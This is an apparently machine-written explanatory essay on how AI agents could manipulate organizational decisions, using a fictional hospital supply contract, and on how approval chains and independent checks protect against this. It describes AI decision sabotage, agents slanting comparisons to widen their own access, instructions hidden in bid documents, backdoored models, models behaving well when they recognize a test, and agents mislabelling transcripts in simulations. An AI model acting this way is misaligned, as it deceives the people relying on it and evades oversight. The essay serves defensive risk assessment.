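# How AI systems could manipulate organizations, and how to protect their decisions

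## How organizations decide, and what it means to manipulate one

Organizational manipulation means steering an organization's decision by covertly distorting how it gathers, passes on, checks or combines information and consent. The target can be a company choosing a supplier, an agency granting a license or a committee setting a budget. The person at the top mostly acts on work that others have already done, such as a summary, a shortlist or a colleague's signature, so a manipulator can change the decision by changing that work, without having to win that person over.

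Embezzlers, suppliers and ambitious department heads were manipulating organizations long before computers existed. AI systems matter here because organizations now give them much of the work that decisions depend on. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, files and payment systems. It may sort the incoming reports, write the briefing, compare the bids and place the order. It could distort a decision because an outsider planted false material in what it reads, because the person running it wanted a particular result, or because it had goals of its own. The AI company Anthropic calls the last case decision sabotage.

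### The parts of a decision

Organizations divide decisions among many people because no one person could do all the work. In his lecture for the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, Herbert Simon (2018) explained that a fully rational choice would require knowing every option, knowing what would follow from each, and having one consistent scale for comparing the results. Real decision-makers fall well short of that, a condition Simon called bounded rationality. On his account, they settle for a satisfactory option instead of the best one, replace vague goals with measurable ones, and divide the task among specialists connected by lines of communication and authority. Simon described large organizations as "machinery for coping with the limits" of human understanding.

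Each of these shortcuts creates an opportunity for manipulation. A buyer who takes the first acceptable offer depends on whoever determines which offer arrives first, and a director who judges a department by one number depends on whoever compiles it.

A *decision path* is every step in a decision, from the first request or report to the act that is hard to undo. When a hospital needs a new scanner, for example, a radiologist complains of blurred images, an engineer confirms the fault, an analyst compares three machines, a committee picks one, the finance director signs, and the purchasing office sends an order that the hospital cannot cancel without a penalty.

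An *approval chain* is the series of people or systems that must each approve an action before it goes ahead. When a nurse claims back a train fare, the ward manager and then the accounts office must approve the claim. An *information bottleneck* is a person, document or system that most of a decision-maker's information about a matter must pass through. The analyst's four-page comparison of scanners is a bottleneck if the finance director reads nothing else about them.

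A *committee* combines its members' judgments into one decision under some procedure, as when seven doctors and managers vote on which scanner to buy. A *routine* is a repeated pattern of work that people follow without making a new decision each time. For example, the hospital pharmacy orders more saline whenever the stock falls below a set level.

### Formal and real authority

The finance director in this example has the right to refuse the scanner, but may have very little control over which scanner the hospital buys. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over a decision real authority. They point to companies where shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. The gap between formal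 and real authority arises from differences in information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less than the subordinate, and whose aims do not conflict too much with the subordinate's, does better to accept the proposal.

The two economists put this into a small model. A boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical at the outset, and at least one of them would be a disaster. Each spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. The subordinate then reports on whichever projects the subordinate cares to mention, and the boss chooses. A boss who has learned the facts picks the project that suits the boss best. A boss who has not learned them accepts the recommendation, since a blind choice might land on the disaster. If neither knows anything,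 nothing goes ahead. The boss's expected gain is then

*U* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the gain from the boss's own favorite project, *α* is the fraction of that gain the boss can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs the boss to find out.

For illustration, suppose the boss fully understands one matter in five (*E* = 0.2), the subordinate fully understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), and the subordinate's favorite project is worth half as much to the boss as the best one (*α* = 0.5). The boss then follows the subordinate's recommendation on 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all matters, although the subordinate has no right to decide any of them. The boss gains an average of 0.56*B* before the cost of effort, compared with 0.92*B* if the subordinate wanted exactly what the boss wants.

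The same equation gives the value of checking. A small increase in *E* is worth (1 − *αe*)·*B* per unit to the boss, so the more the boss trusts the subordinate's aims and diligence, the less reason the boss has to check. With the numbers above, checking is worth 0.55*B* per unit. A boss who wrongly believed that *α* was 1 would put it at 0.1*B*, less than a fifth of its true value. Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as a fixed feature of the relationship and do not study a boss who has misjudged it. In a real office the boss has to guess *α*, and when the guess is too high, the boss both accepts a manipulator's recommendation and stops looking for reasons to reject it.

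In the model, several everyday conditions push real authority downwards: overload, urgency, a habit of not interfering in small matters, and oversight split among several superiors. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished. Many board members have probably been in a similar position.

It is not necessarily a fault for junior staff to hold real authority. In the model, subordinates also work harder at finding good projects when the boss is less likely to override them, and a finance director who reinvestigated every scanner would get through very few. Assessors can look beyond the organization chart, which shows formal authority and will seldom include an AI agent. An agent that reads all the bids and writes the only comparison may still hold most of the real authority over the purchase.

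The model leaves out much of what manipulators do. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify instantly and at no cost, from soft information, which the recipient cannot verify and must treat as only a suggestion. Their subordinate can withhold facts about a project but cannot forge them. In real organizations, subordinates can forge facts, and so can outsiders who get a false document into the file.

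### How much people settle before anyone approves

Field research on companies fits the model reasonably well. Cyert, Simon and Trow (1956), in *Observation of a Business Decision*, followed one company's decision about electronic data-processing equipment (an early computer). They argued that decision-makers start with almost none of what economic theory assumed they had: a list of options, knowledge of each option's consequences, and a single scale, usually profit, for ranking them. People in the company had to search for options and then for the consequences of each. Some consequences were too intangible to express as profit. Somebody even had to find the problem first and bring it to the organization's attention. People searched for a satisfactory option, one that would reach a stated goal while meeting various side conditions.

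So when an executive says yes or no at the end, other people have already framed the question and listed the options. One company's computer purchase can't show how common this is, but Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School found something similar when he traced investment projects through a large diversified company for his 1970 book *Managing the Resource Allocation Process*.

Bower described three processes. The first is definition, in which people close to the factory or the product notice a shortfall, such as too little capacity, and work out a project in technical and financial terms. The second is impetus, in which a division manager decides whether to stake their reputation on the project. Senior executives see the project last and rarely turn it down. They influence it mostly indirectly, through the third process, which is setting the context: the company's structure, the measures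 it uses to judge managers, and the rewards tied to those measures. A division manager whose bonus depends on sales growth will back different projects from one whose bonus depends on costs, so top management has shaped the proposals before reading any of them.

An organization can take years to get from a first request to a final commitment. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, in *Estructura de los procesos de decisiones “no estructurados”*, the Spanish translation of a 1976 field study, examined 25 important decisions, including an airline's purchase of a jet and a hospital's purchase of radiology equipment. They define a decision as a specific commitment to action, usually of resources, and a decision process as everything from the first stimulus to that commitment. Of the 23 processes whose length they could establish, eight took less than a year, seven took one to two years, and six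 took more than four. In a process that takes years, many people handle the material, and few of them will be present when someone signs.

All this research has a weakness that matters for mapping a decision path. The 25 accounts came from teams of students who mostly interviewed managers after the event, and Mintzberg and colleagues concede that some false starts went unreported. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, relay the sharper criticism that interviewers who expect neat stages ask about stages, and that managers remember events as more logical than they were. They also argue that many decisions have no clear time or place, and compare tracing a decision back into an organization to tracing a wave back into the ocean.

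They are probably right about many decisions, and an assessor who looks for the moment of choice may not find one. An act that is hard to undo, such as a payment, a signed contract or a published ruling, is easier to find because it has a date and a record even when the thinking behind it has neither. Langley and colleagues criticize working backwards from such an act as a way of building theory, but it is good enough for protecting a payment, provided the assessor expects the path to branch and run into other decisions.

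### Testing the definition on hard cases

The definition of organizational manipulation has three parts: someone or something steers the organization, does so covertly, and does so by distorting how the organization handles information or consent. Borderline cases show why each part is needed.

Open lobbying does not count as manipulation. Suppose a trade association writes to a ministry under its own name and urges it to drop a safety rule. The letter may be one-sided and even a little misleading, but the officials know who sent it and what the sender wants, so they can discount it accordingly. The same arguments would count as manipulation if the association arranged for them to appear to come from an independent institute, because the officials would then be misled about their source when weighing them.

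An honest but biased summary is harder to classify, but by the definition used here it is not manipulation, because nobody is steering the decision. Simon recounts a study he did with Dearborn in which businessmen read a description of a company from a teaching casebook. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization, though none of them was trying to steer anything. An analyst with the same habits of mind could write a lopsided briefing in good faith. Its readers would also lose the doubts and raw evidence behind its conclusions, a loss known as uncertainty absorption.

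The harm can be identical, though, and the distinction is harder to apply to AI. An agent's comparisons of bids might lean towards one supplier across hundreds of purchases. That pattern would justify an investigation, but it would not be enough to tell whether the agent had a hidden aim or a crude preference for familiar brand names. Most defenses don't depend on knowing which. An independent check, which uses evidence the proposer did not supply and could not alter, catches a slanted summary whatever caused the slant. Motive matters later, when the organization decides whether to keep using the agent.

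Deceiving a single clerk can amount to manipulating an organization. Suppose a thief sends an accounts clerk a false invoice and the clerk pays it. The clerk is spending the company's money on the company's authority, and the thief has corrupted the information on which the company pays its bills. This is the limiting case, in which one person makes up almost the whole decision path. If the thief tricked the clerk out of the clerk's own savings, the company would not have made any decision. If the thief broke into the company's bank account and moved the money directly, that would be theft without manipulation, because nobody at the company would have consented to a payment.

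The last case involves no false beliefs. Three members of the hospital's committee must decide whether to buy a scanner. They agree that the hospital should buy it if and only if the machine is good enough and the hospital can afford it. Their honest opinions are as follows.

| | Good enough? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
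| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the committee votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, each premise passes by two to one and the hospital buys the scanner. If the members vote directly on the purchase, it fails by two to one. Each member's opinions are consistent, but the majority opinions in the bottom row contradict the rule that all three accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

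The difficulty remains even if the voting rule changes. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit considered procedures that count all members equally and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that proposition. They proved that every such procedure fails to produce a complete and consistent set of group opinions for some combinations of members whose own opinions are consistent. A committee therefore has to give something up, and usually it stops voting on every proposition and votes only on the premises or only on the conclusion.

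Now suppose the committee's secretary, who may be a person or an AI agent, has read the members' written comments and can predict the table. The secretary wants the scanner, so they draft a ballot with two questions and present this format as a formality. Nobody has lied about the machine or the budget, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong in any of the papers, but the members don't know that the form of the ballot decided the outcome.

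Both procedures are respectable, so buying the scanner is as much the committee's will as not buying it, and there is no true verdict from which the secretary led the committee astray. A committee that fixes its procedure before anyone knows how the members lean can accept either answer as its own. Here the secretary distorted the decision by picking the procedure to fit the members' known opinions and hiding the reason. To cover this, the definition has to mention how an organization *combines* information and consent. This kind of manipulation usually works through agenda control, the power over which options a group considers, in what order and under what voting procedure.

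### Official definitions and their target

Two official texts on AI describe something close to this, and both treat people's minds and conduct as the target. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation among the few risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. This risk covers the strategic distortion of human behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

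The mention of high-stakes decision-makers is useful because it clearly covers a minister or a company board. It fits the junior analyst who writes the minister's briefing, or the accounts clerk, less well. The listed means are also narrow. A secretary who picks a convenient ballot affects behavior by changing what a committee does, but persuades nobody, and calling this deception would stretch the word.

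Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets a threshold for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities at which the company expects to need extra safeguards. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The threshold is defined in terms of contexts, whereas the EU's wording refers to people. It also requires the change to occur over the course of interactions with the model, and a finance director who only reads a memo based on an AI's summary has not interacted with it.

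Both texts concern very large-scale harm, which is reasonable for documents about which models need special precautions. A model below such a threshold may still be able to manipulate a hospital's purchasing, because most damaging decisions in most organizations cause far less harm than the threshold covers.

Experiments on individuals leave a similar gap. In one randomized trial, 233 people weighed financial and emotional choices with help from an AI agent. The odds that they rated a covertly promoted option above the best one were more than five times as high with a manipulative agent as with a neutral one. The choices were hypothetical and low-stakes, and each person made them alone. The result is some evidence of how easily an agent might sway one reader of a briefing, but the trial didn't test whether a second approver or a committee would have stopped the error.

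### What fraud records can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on how approvals and checks fail comes from fraud. Court files, audit reports, insurance claims and complaints to the police are good evidence because they often record in detail who signed, what they looked at before signing, which check they skipped, and how the scheme came to light. A file might show, for instance, that three managers approved a payment, which would appear as three safeguards on an organization chart, but that all three relied on the same forged invoice. This is a common-source failure, in which several checks fail at once because they all relied on the same false input.

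The records are much less reliable for judging how often such frauds happen, because they contain only the ones that somebody noticed. If a year had 100 crude frauds and 100 subtle ones, and investigators uncovered 80% of the crude and 10% of the subtle, the records would hold 80 crude cases and 10 subtle ones. A reader would conclude that crude fraud is eight times as common. The records also tend to omit attempts that a control quietly stopped, so a count of failures is a poor measure of how well the control usually works.

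The records also cannot show how an AI system would behave, because the people in them mostly wanted money, feared prison and had limited time. An AI agent might pursue some other goal, or repeat a small distortion across thousands of transactions, each too small to trigger a review. It might also be clumsier than a human fraudster, or leave fuller logs of what it did. Experiments with AI agents are a better source on those questions, although they usually take place in simulated companies with simpler controls than real companies have.

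## Choosing which decisions to protect, and from whom

A large organization makes thousands of decisions a year and can check only some of them carefully, so an assessor starts by choosing the ones that most need protection. The assessor also has to identify who or what might distort them, because a defense that stops a forger may do nothing about a biased AI system.

### A supplier contract from complaint to signature

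A fictional group of five hospitals buys its sterile gowns, drapes and gloves from one company. Deliveries keep arriving late, so the group plans to switch to another supplier under a three-year contract worth $2.4 million. The decision path has eight steps, during which an AI agent gathers the bids and writes a three-page comparison, the head of surgical services recommends a bidder, a finance manager checks the cost, and a purchasing committee of five people votes.

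| Step | Who handles it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report late deliveries and ask for a new supplier | Nurses, head of surgical services | A few loud complaints stand in for the whole record |
| 2. Pull the past year's delivery records | AI agent | The agent counts late deliveries in a misleading way |
| 3. Invite bids | AI agent | A good supplier never hears about the contract |
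| 4. Read the bids, certificates and references | AI agent | A bidder sends forged papers, or text meant to steer the agent |
| 5. Write the comparison | AI agent | Omissions, wording or weights favor one bidder |
| 6. Recommend a bidder | Head of surgical services | The head reads only the comparison |
| 7. Check the cost | Finance manager | The manager checks the comparison's sums and never opens the bids |
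| 8. Vote, end the old contract and sign the new one | Committee, purchasing office | Members assume that someone else has looked into the supplier |

The comparison in step 5 is the point most exposed to manipulation. If the department head, the finance manager and the committee read nothing else about the bidders, all three of their approvals depend on a three-page document written by one AI agent.

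The invitations in step 3 are easier to overlook. If the agent doesn't invite a good supplier, the comparison can still be entirely accurate, and nobody who reads it will notice the omission.

Step 8 contains two acts that are hard to undo, and the letter to the old supplier may be the more dangerous one. Once that supplier has promised its stock to other customers, the hospitals cannot easily go back to it, even if they have signed nothing new. Checks therefore need to happen before the letter goes out, and an assessor who looked only for the signature would schedule them too late.

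### Four sources of distortion

The committee could receive a false or slanted comparison for several quite different reasons.

Outsiders may use AI as a tool. A bidder could have an AI system write glowing references from customers who do not exist, or forge a convincing sterility certificate. The hospitals' own agent would then do its job properly, but with false information. In a September report on misuse of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI lets attackers work faster, at more points and with fewer resources. The report was discussing cyberattacks, so it is only indirect evidence about forged bids.

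If someone has altered the hospitals' AI agent or instructed it to serve another party, it can slant the comparison even when every bid is honest. An employee with a friend at one of the bidders might change the agent's instructions, or the company that sells the agent might make it favor suppliers that pay the company a commission. A bidder might hide text in its documents, and the agent might obey it as if it came from the hospitals. Someone might also have trained a backdoor into the model, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.

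The AI system may pursue aims of its own, as in decision sabotage. Without being asked, the agent might favor a bidder whose ordering software would give it wider access to the hospitals' systems. This is the least familiar possibility, but it has some experimental support. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw AI agents mislabel transcripts to shape what happened later.

Finally, the output may have a bias that nobody intended. The agent might score long bids above short ones, or favor companies that appear often in its training data. This is not manipulation, but the hospitals could still end up with the wrong supplier.

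These sources can overlap. A bidder that forges a reference and hides instructions in the same file is both deceiving the agent and trying to take it over.

### Defenses that work without knowing the source

An independent check works against all four sources. Suppose a committee member finds two hospitals that already buy from the leading bidder, without using the bidder's list of references, and phones them. If the bidder often delivers late, the calls will probably reveal it, whether a forger, a disloyal employee, an agent with its own aims or a clumsy scoring method kept the problem out of the comparison.

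Some measures that take less effort are similarly broad. The purchasing office can attach the original bids to the comparison, so readers can check a few figures against them. The committee can decide how much price and reliability will count before any bids arrive, which leaves less room to adjust the scoring later. The hospitals can also let the agent write the comparison without giving it the power to end a contract.

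A check can be independent of one source of error but not of another. A second copy of the same AI model, reading the same bids, would accept the same forged certificate, would probably repeat the same bias, and might share a backdoor. A model from a different developer would protect better against a backdoor or a bias, but it would still be reading the forged certificate. The phone calls help because they add evidence from outside the bids.

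Other defenses depend much more on the source.

| Source | Defense aimed at it | What that defense misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders using AI | Confirm each bidder's identity and verify its certificates | An agent that slants genuine documents |
| AI altered or instructed by someone else | Restrict and record changes to the agent's instructions, and find out who pays its seller | Biases and aims that arose in training |
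| AI with aims of its own | Ask for the developer's tests of the model's goals, and keep its permissions narrow | Forged bids, which can fool a perfectly loyal agent |
| Unintended bias | Rerun old comparisons with the bidders' names exchanged | A system that recognizes the test and behaves well |

Unintended bias is the easiest of the four to measure, because nobody is trying to hide it. Suppose the hospitals rerun 200 old comparisons with the names of the top two bidders swapped. If only the bids matter, the other name should win every time. If the same name still wins in 40 of them, the agent may be responding to the name. Chance could explain some of those 40, since AI models can give different answers to the same question, so the hospitals should also rerun the comparisons unchanged and count how often the winner changes.

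The same test would catch a crude instruction to favor one company, but it is much weaker against a system that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. Legal penalties can't deter a bias, though they may deter a bidder or an employee.

### Anthropic's assessment of decision sabotage

Customers can do least about manipulation that stems from an AI system's own aims, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Anthropic has published some of its reasoning about this risk, though that reasoning covers governments rather than hospitals. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed the risk as the ninth of nine pathways to catastrophe.

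Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, includes a pathway named "decision sabotage within major governments". In this pathway, a model with the chance to significantly shape what information and ideas reach important decision-makers uses it to influence government actions in ways that extend what the model can do or serve its other interests. Anthropic believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers' own use of the models.

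Anthropic rated the pathway "high frequency, moderate complexity", meaning that a model would have to misbehave often and that the misbehavior would be moderately hard to carry out. To sway a government, a model would have to choose what to show decision-makers and their advisers over many interactions, without becoming obvious enough to raise concerns. By contrast, Anthropic gave "low frequency, high complexity" to a model secretly copying itself out of the company, which would take a few very difficult actions.

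Three factors reduced the risk in Anthropic's view:

- *No consistent propensity* (strong). Anthropic did not believe the model had goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions, and thought this largely sufficient to rule the risk out, because the pathway needs frequent actions in many contexts.
- *Restricted use* (moderate). Governments, and especially legislatures, tend to adopt new technology cautiously, and AI models did not have a public reputation for being highly reliable.
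- *Monitoring* (weak). Anthropic sees much less of what happens at its customers than of its own internal use. It still thought a government would have a fairly good chance of noticing, either from the model's visible reasoning or from clumsy or inexplicable recommendations.

The strong factor has some weaknesses. Anthropic based its view that the model would behave the same way in government work on "a few very lightweight assessments". It also could not fully rule out a backdoor planted by an adversary. It had seen no successful attack of that kind and thought one was unlikely to succeed, but it knew too little about how governments use the model to be confident that its tests would find a backdoor.

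That factor also applies poorly to a hospital group. A model might need hundreds of small distortions to change a government's policy, but one slanted comparison could decide a $2.4 million contract. A model that misbehaves only occasionally, in unusual circumstances, would be enough to cause that. Anthropic said its case against this occasional misbehavior was somewhat weaker than its case against persistent hidden goals.

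### Changes to the rating during 2026

Anthropic's overall rating for this kind of risk rose between February and April 2026. The February edition of its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". The April document left out the government pathway and others that depend on outside use, because only a small group of customers had access to the model.

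The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included the pathway again, under the milder name of undermining decisions within major governments. The overall rating rose to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The higher rating therefore reflects lower confidence in the whole assessment more than any new finding about government briefings or advisers.

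The August report gives customers a more useful hint. Anthropic considered catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use, but it was less confident that harm from outside use would be mitigated. It rated mitigation "somewhat likely" for outside use and "likely" for most of the internal threats.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was more critical of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he leaned towards a rating of "medium" and pointed out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". He also objected that Anthropic concentrates on deliberate harm and gives too little weight to the damage an AI system can do incidentally while pursuing another goal. This criticism seems fair for an ordinary organization, where an agent trying only to complete a purchase could leave out an awkward fact about a bidder.

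The August rating received little outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms for future work. An assessor could not count this review as an independent check, because Anthropic supplied all the evidence.

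The scope of the ratings matters at least as much as their level. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. By April it had excluded both "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and the August report excluded honest mistakes too. The August rating covers neither forged bids nor most unintended biases. All the ratings concern catastrophes, so a hospital group can't treat a "low" rating as an estimate of the risk to its purchasing.

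### Whether slow adoption still protects governments

Anthropic's argument from restricted use is the one most likely to go out of date. Part of the reason is in the February documents. Anthropic already expected major governments to use Claude Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree, and it separately assessed Claude Gov, a variant of an earlier model. Governments were clearly adopting the technology, but it was unclear whether they were using it where it could influence important decisions.

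Anthropic set a reasonable test for this in its February assessment. It assumed that no major government relied on Claude heavily enough for the model to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. It said that credible evidence that a major government using Claude relied this heavily on *any* language model could undermine the assumption.

An example from outside national government shows how this kind of use can begin. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Claude is helping teams respond to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Staff at the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa used to take up to a day to write each situation report, and now finish in less than an hour. Officials read these reports to learn where an outbreak is spreading and what the response lacks, so the reports inform decisions. However, the account comes from the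 company that sells Claude. It doesn't establish how much of each report Claude writes or how closely staff check it, and it doesn't show Claude distorting anything.

This case suggests that caution in a legislature offers little protection to an office that drafts reports under pressure. The office has a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, and legislators may later rely on its reports. This one case can't show that a major government has crossed Anthropic's line.

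Adoption rates would not show how much AI could influence an organization's decisions either, so the assessor has to look at individual decision paths. If only 5% of a ministry's staff use AI, but they include the team that writes the minister's morning briefing, AI could influence much of what the minister knows. In another ministry, 80% of the staff might use AI to translate routine letters, with almost no effect on policy. A hospital group with a single AI agent may look like a cautious adopter in a survey, even though that agent writes the comparison behind every large purchase.

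### Are organizations harder to manipulate than individuals?

There is a good argument that organizations are harder to manipulate than individuals, because a manipulator has to get past several people with different training and interests. When a hospital buys surgical gowns, the surgeon cares about gowns that tear, and the finance manager cares about hidden charges. The organization also keeps records that someone can inspect later. Weeks may pass between the first bid and the signature, and an unhappy customer of the bidder might speak up in that time. Anthropic's "high frequency" rating for governments is based on the similar idea that one well-placed lie would not be enough.

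There are also good reasons to think an organization is easier to manipulate than an individual. Its members know different things. The nurses know which gloves split and the finance manager knows what they cost, but perhaps nobody knows both. People defer to whoever seems better informed, as the boss does in Aghion and Tirole's model, and each approver can assume that another one has checked the supplier. Someone buying gloves for their own use sees the price, tries the gloves on and suffers if they leak, but no member of the purchasing committee does all three.

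Organizations also give an outsider many chances. Suppose a company has 40 clerks who can each pay a small invoice without anyone else's approval, and each has a 2% chance of falling for a particular false invoice. If the outsider sends it to all 40, and the clerks err independently, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With only one such clerk, it would be 2%.

Which argument is right depends mostly on how many people, documents or systems a manipulator has to influence to change the outcome. Suppose that the head of surgical services tries out the gowns, the finance manager works from the original bids and a committee member phones other customers, and that any of them can stop the purchase. A manipulator then has to distort three separate sources of evidence, and the hospital group is harder to mislead than any of the three people alone. If all three rely on the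 comparison instead, the manipulator needs to distort only one document. The group may then be easier to mislead than one careful buyer, because nobody feels responsible for the whole decision.

A record protects the hospitals only if someone who isn't involved in the decision reads it and the agent under suspicion didn't write it. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to look for new evidence. Otherwise, it mainly gives an outsider more time to try to influence the decision.

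AI can move an organization from the group that is harder to manipulate to the easier one without anybody noticing. The department head, the finance manager and the committee's secretary might each ask the same AI model to summarize the bids. They would look like three separate readers, but a single bias or backdoor could mislead all of them. Widespread use of one model also makes a "high frequency" rating less reassuring. A human manipulator would need months of meetings to influence dozens of advisers, but a model they all consult already interacts with them as part of its ordinary work.

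### Ranking the decisions

An assessor can put decisions in a rough order by combining four things: the stakes, how reversible the decision is, how many independent sources support it, and how much of its path AI handles. One simple formula is

*P* = *S* × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *a*) / (1 + *n*)

where *P* is the decision's priority and *S* is the money committed before anyone would probably notice a mistake. The letter *r* stands for the fraction of that money the organization could recover or avoid paying once it did notice. The letter *a* is the fraction of the steps on the path that AI handles, and *n* is the number of independent sources.

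To find *n*, the assessor lists the facts that would change the decision if they were false. For each fact, the assessor counts the sources that do not depend on one another and that the proposer neither supplied nor could alter. The lowest count is *n*, because a manipulator can choose to falsify the fact with the fewest such sources. For the supply contract, the finance manager can check the new prices against past invoices, so the fact about prices has one independent source. The only evidence that the new supplier delivers on time comes from references in its own bid, so *n* is zero, however many people approve the contract.

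The formula uses 1 + *a* because outsiders can distort a decision even when the organization uses no AI itself. A path that AI handles entirely gets twice the priority of one that it doesn't touch. This weighting is a rule of thumb that isn't based on loss data, and another assessor might reasonably give AI more weight. Anthropic gives some support for including *a*, because it considered serious harm very unlikely where people closely review a model's work and highly plausible where models carry out significant technical work with very little oversight.

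The hospital group might rank four of its decisions as follows.

| Decision | *S* | *r* | *a* | *n* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the supplier of sterile goods | $2.4 million | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | $1.2 million |
| Rebuild an operating theater | $4 million | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3 | $0.9 million |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $400,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.6 million |
| Reorder small items automatically | $375,000 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | $0.3 million |

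The supply contract comes first for protection. The group can leave after one year out of three and avoid two-thirds of the spending, but AI handles four of the eight steps in the decision. The operating theater costs more and is harder to undo, but it comes second because the hospitals' own engineers, an outside surveyor and a safety inspector each check the plans separately.

The other two decisions are easy to miss. A change of bank details looks clerical, but it could send a month's payments to a thief, with no prospect of getting them back. The small reorders average $250, too little to review individually. But the agent places 6,000 a year and the group examines them once a quarter, so $375,000 could go out before anyone noticed a pattern. Small decisions belong together in the ranking when the same distortion could affect all of them.

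The numbers can also help the hospitals decide what to fix. If the hospitals find one independent source on the new supplier's deliveries, *n* rises to one and the contract's priority falls by half, to $0.6 million. Calling a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details would have the same effect on that decision, and would take a few minutes.

*P* is useful only for ranking decisions, not for forecasting losses. The assessor should vary the guesses and check whether the ranking changes. If the supply contract had no early exit, its priority would triple from $1.2 million to $3.6 million. If AI took over half the steps in the theater project, its priority would rise to about $1.1 million, nearly level with the contract's original $1.2 million. Two decisions that close should get the same protection.

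Money is sometimes the wrong measure of a decision's importance. Gowns that are not properly sterile could infect patients, and a public agency that wrongly refuses a license may take away someone's livelihood. It is simpler to put any decision that could cause death, serious injury or a lasting loss of rights at the top of the list than to invent a price for the harm. Under that rule, the supply contract would come first even if it cost a tenth as much.

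The ranking goes out of date whenever an AI agent takes over another step or someone drops an outside source to save time. The hospitals might stop sending the surveyor to inspect building work because the agent's reports have always looked fine. The theater project would then tie with the supply contract for first place among the four, at $1.2 million, even though its budget hadn't changed.

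## Making approval chains more than repeated signatures

If all three people approving the hospital group's supply contract rely on the AI agent's comparison, a flaw in it can mislead all of them. How well an approval chain protects a decision depends less on the number of approvers than on where each one gets their evidence.

### How several approvals become one

Suppose each of *n* approvers misses a bad proposal with probability *m*. If their mistakes are unrelated, the proposal gets through only when everyone misses it, which happens with probability *m*ⁿ. With *m* = 0.2, one approver lets through 20% of bad proposals, two let through 4%, and three let through 0.8%, so adding approvers appears to help a lot.

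Now suppose that, with probability *c*, all the approvers rely on the same false input and it fools all of them. In the remaining cases they make separate mistakes, as before. The probability that the chain fails is then

*F* = *c* + (1 − *c*)·*m*ⁿ

The table shows *F* when *m* is 0.2.

| Approvers | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
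| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 10.1% |

When *c* is 0.1, adding a fourth approver lowers the failure rate only from 10.7% to 10.1%, and a hundred approvers could not bring it below 10%. Halving *c* while keeping three approvers would lower the rate to 5.8%.

In the formula, *c* is a fixed share of bad proposals, which is reasonable for honest mistakes but too optimistic for manipulation. A manipulator who knows that every approver relies on the comparison will focus on distorting it, so *c* could be close to 1 among the manipulator's bad proposals. An organization that estimates *c* from past clerical errors will therefore overestimate its protection against deliberate distortion.

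The formula also assumes that *m* stays the same as the chain grows, but people may check less carefully when they know that others will check too. Two approvers who each miss 20% of bad proposals together let through 4%. If adding a third makes each of them miss 40%, the longer chain lets through 6.4%, even if the approvers share no false input.

### The cost of another veto

Approvers also sometimes reject good proposals. If each approver accepts 95% of good proposals and their rejections are independent, a chain of three approves about 86% of them (0.95³), and a chain of four approves about 81%.

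*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organizations in which every evaluator must accept a project with those in which any one evaluator can accept it. Requiring everyone's consent lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how many of the incoming projects are bad and on how harmful it is to accept a bad project or reject a good one.

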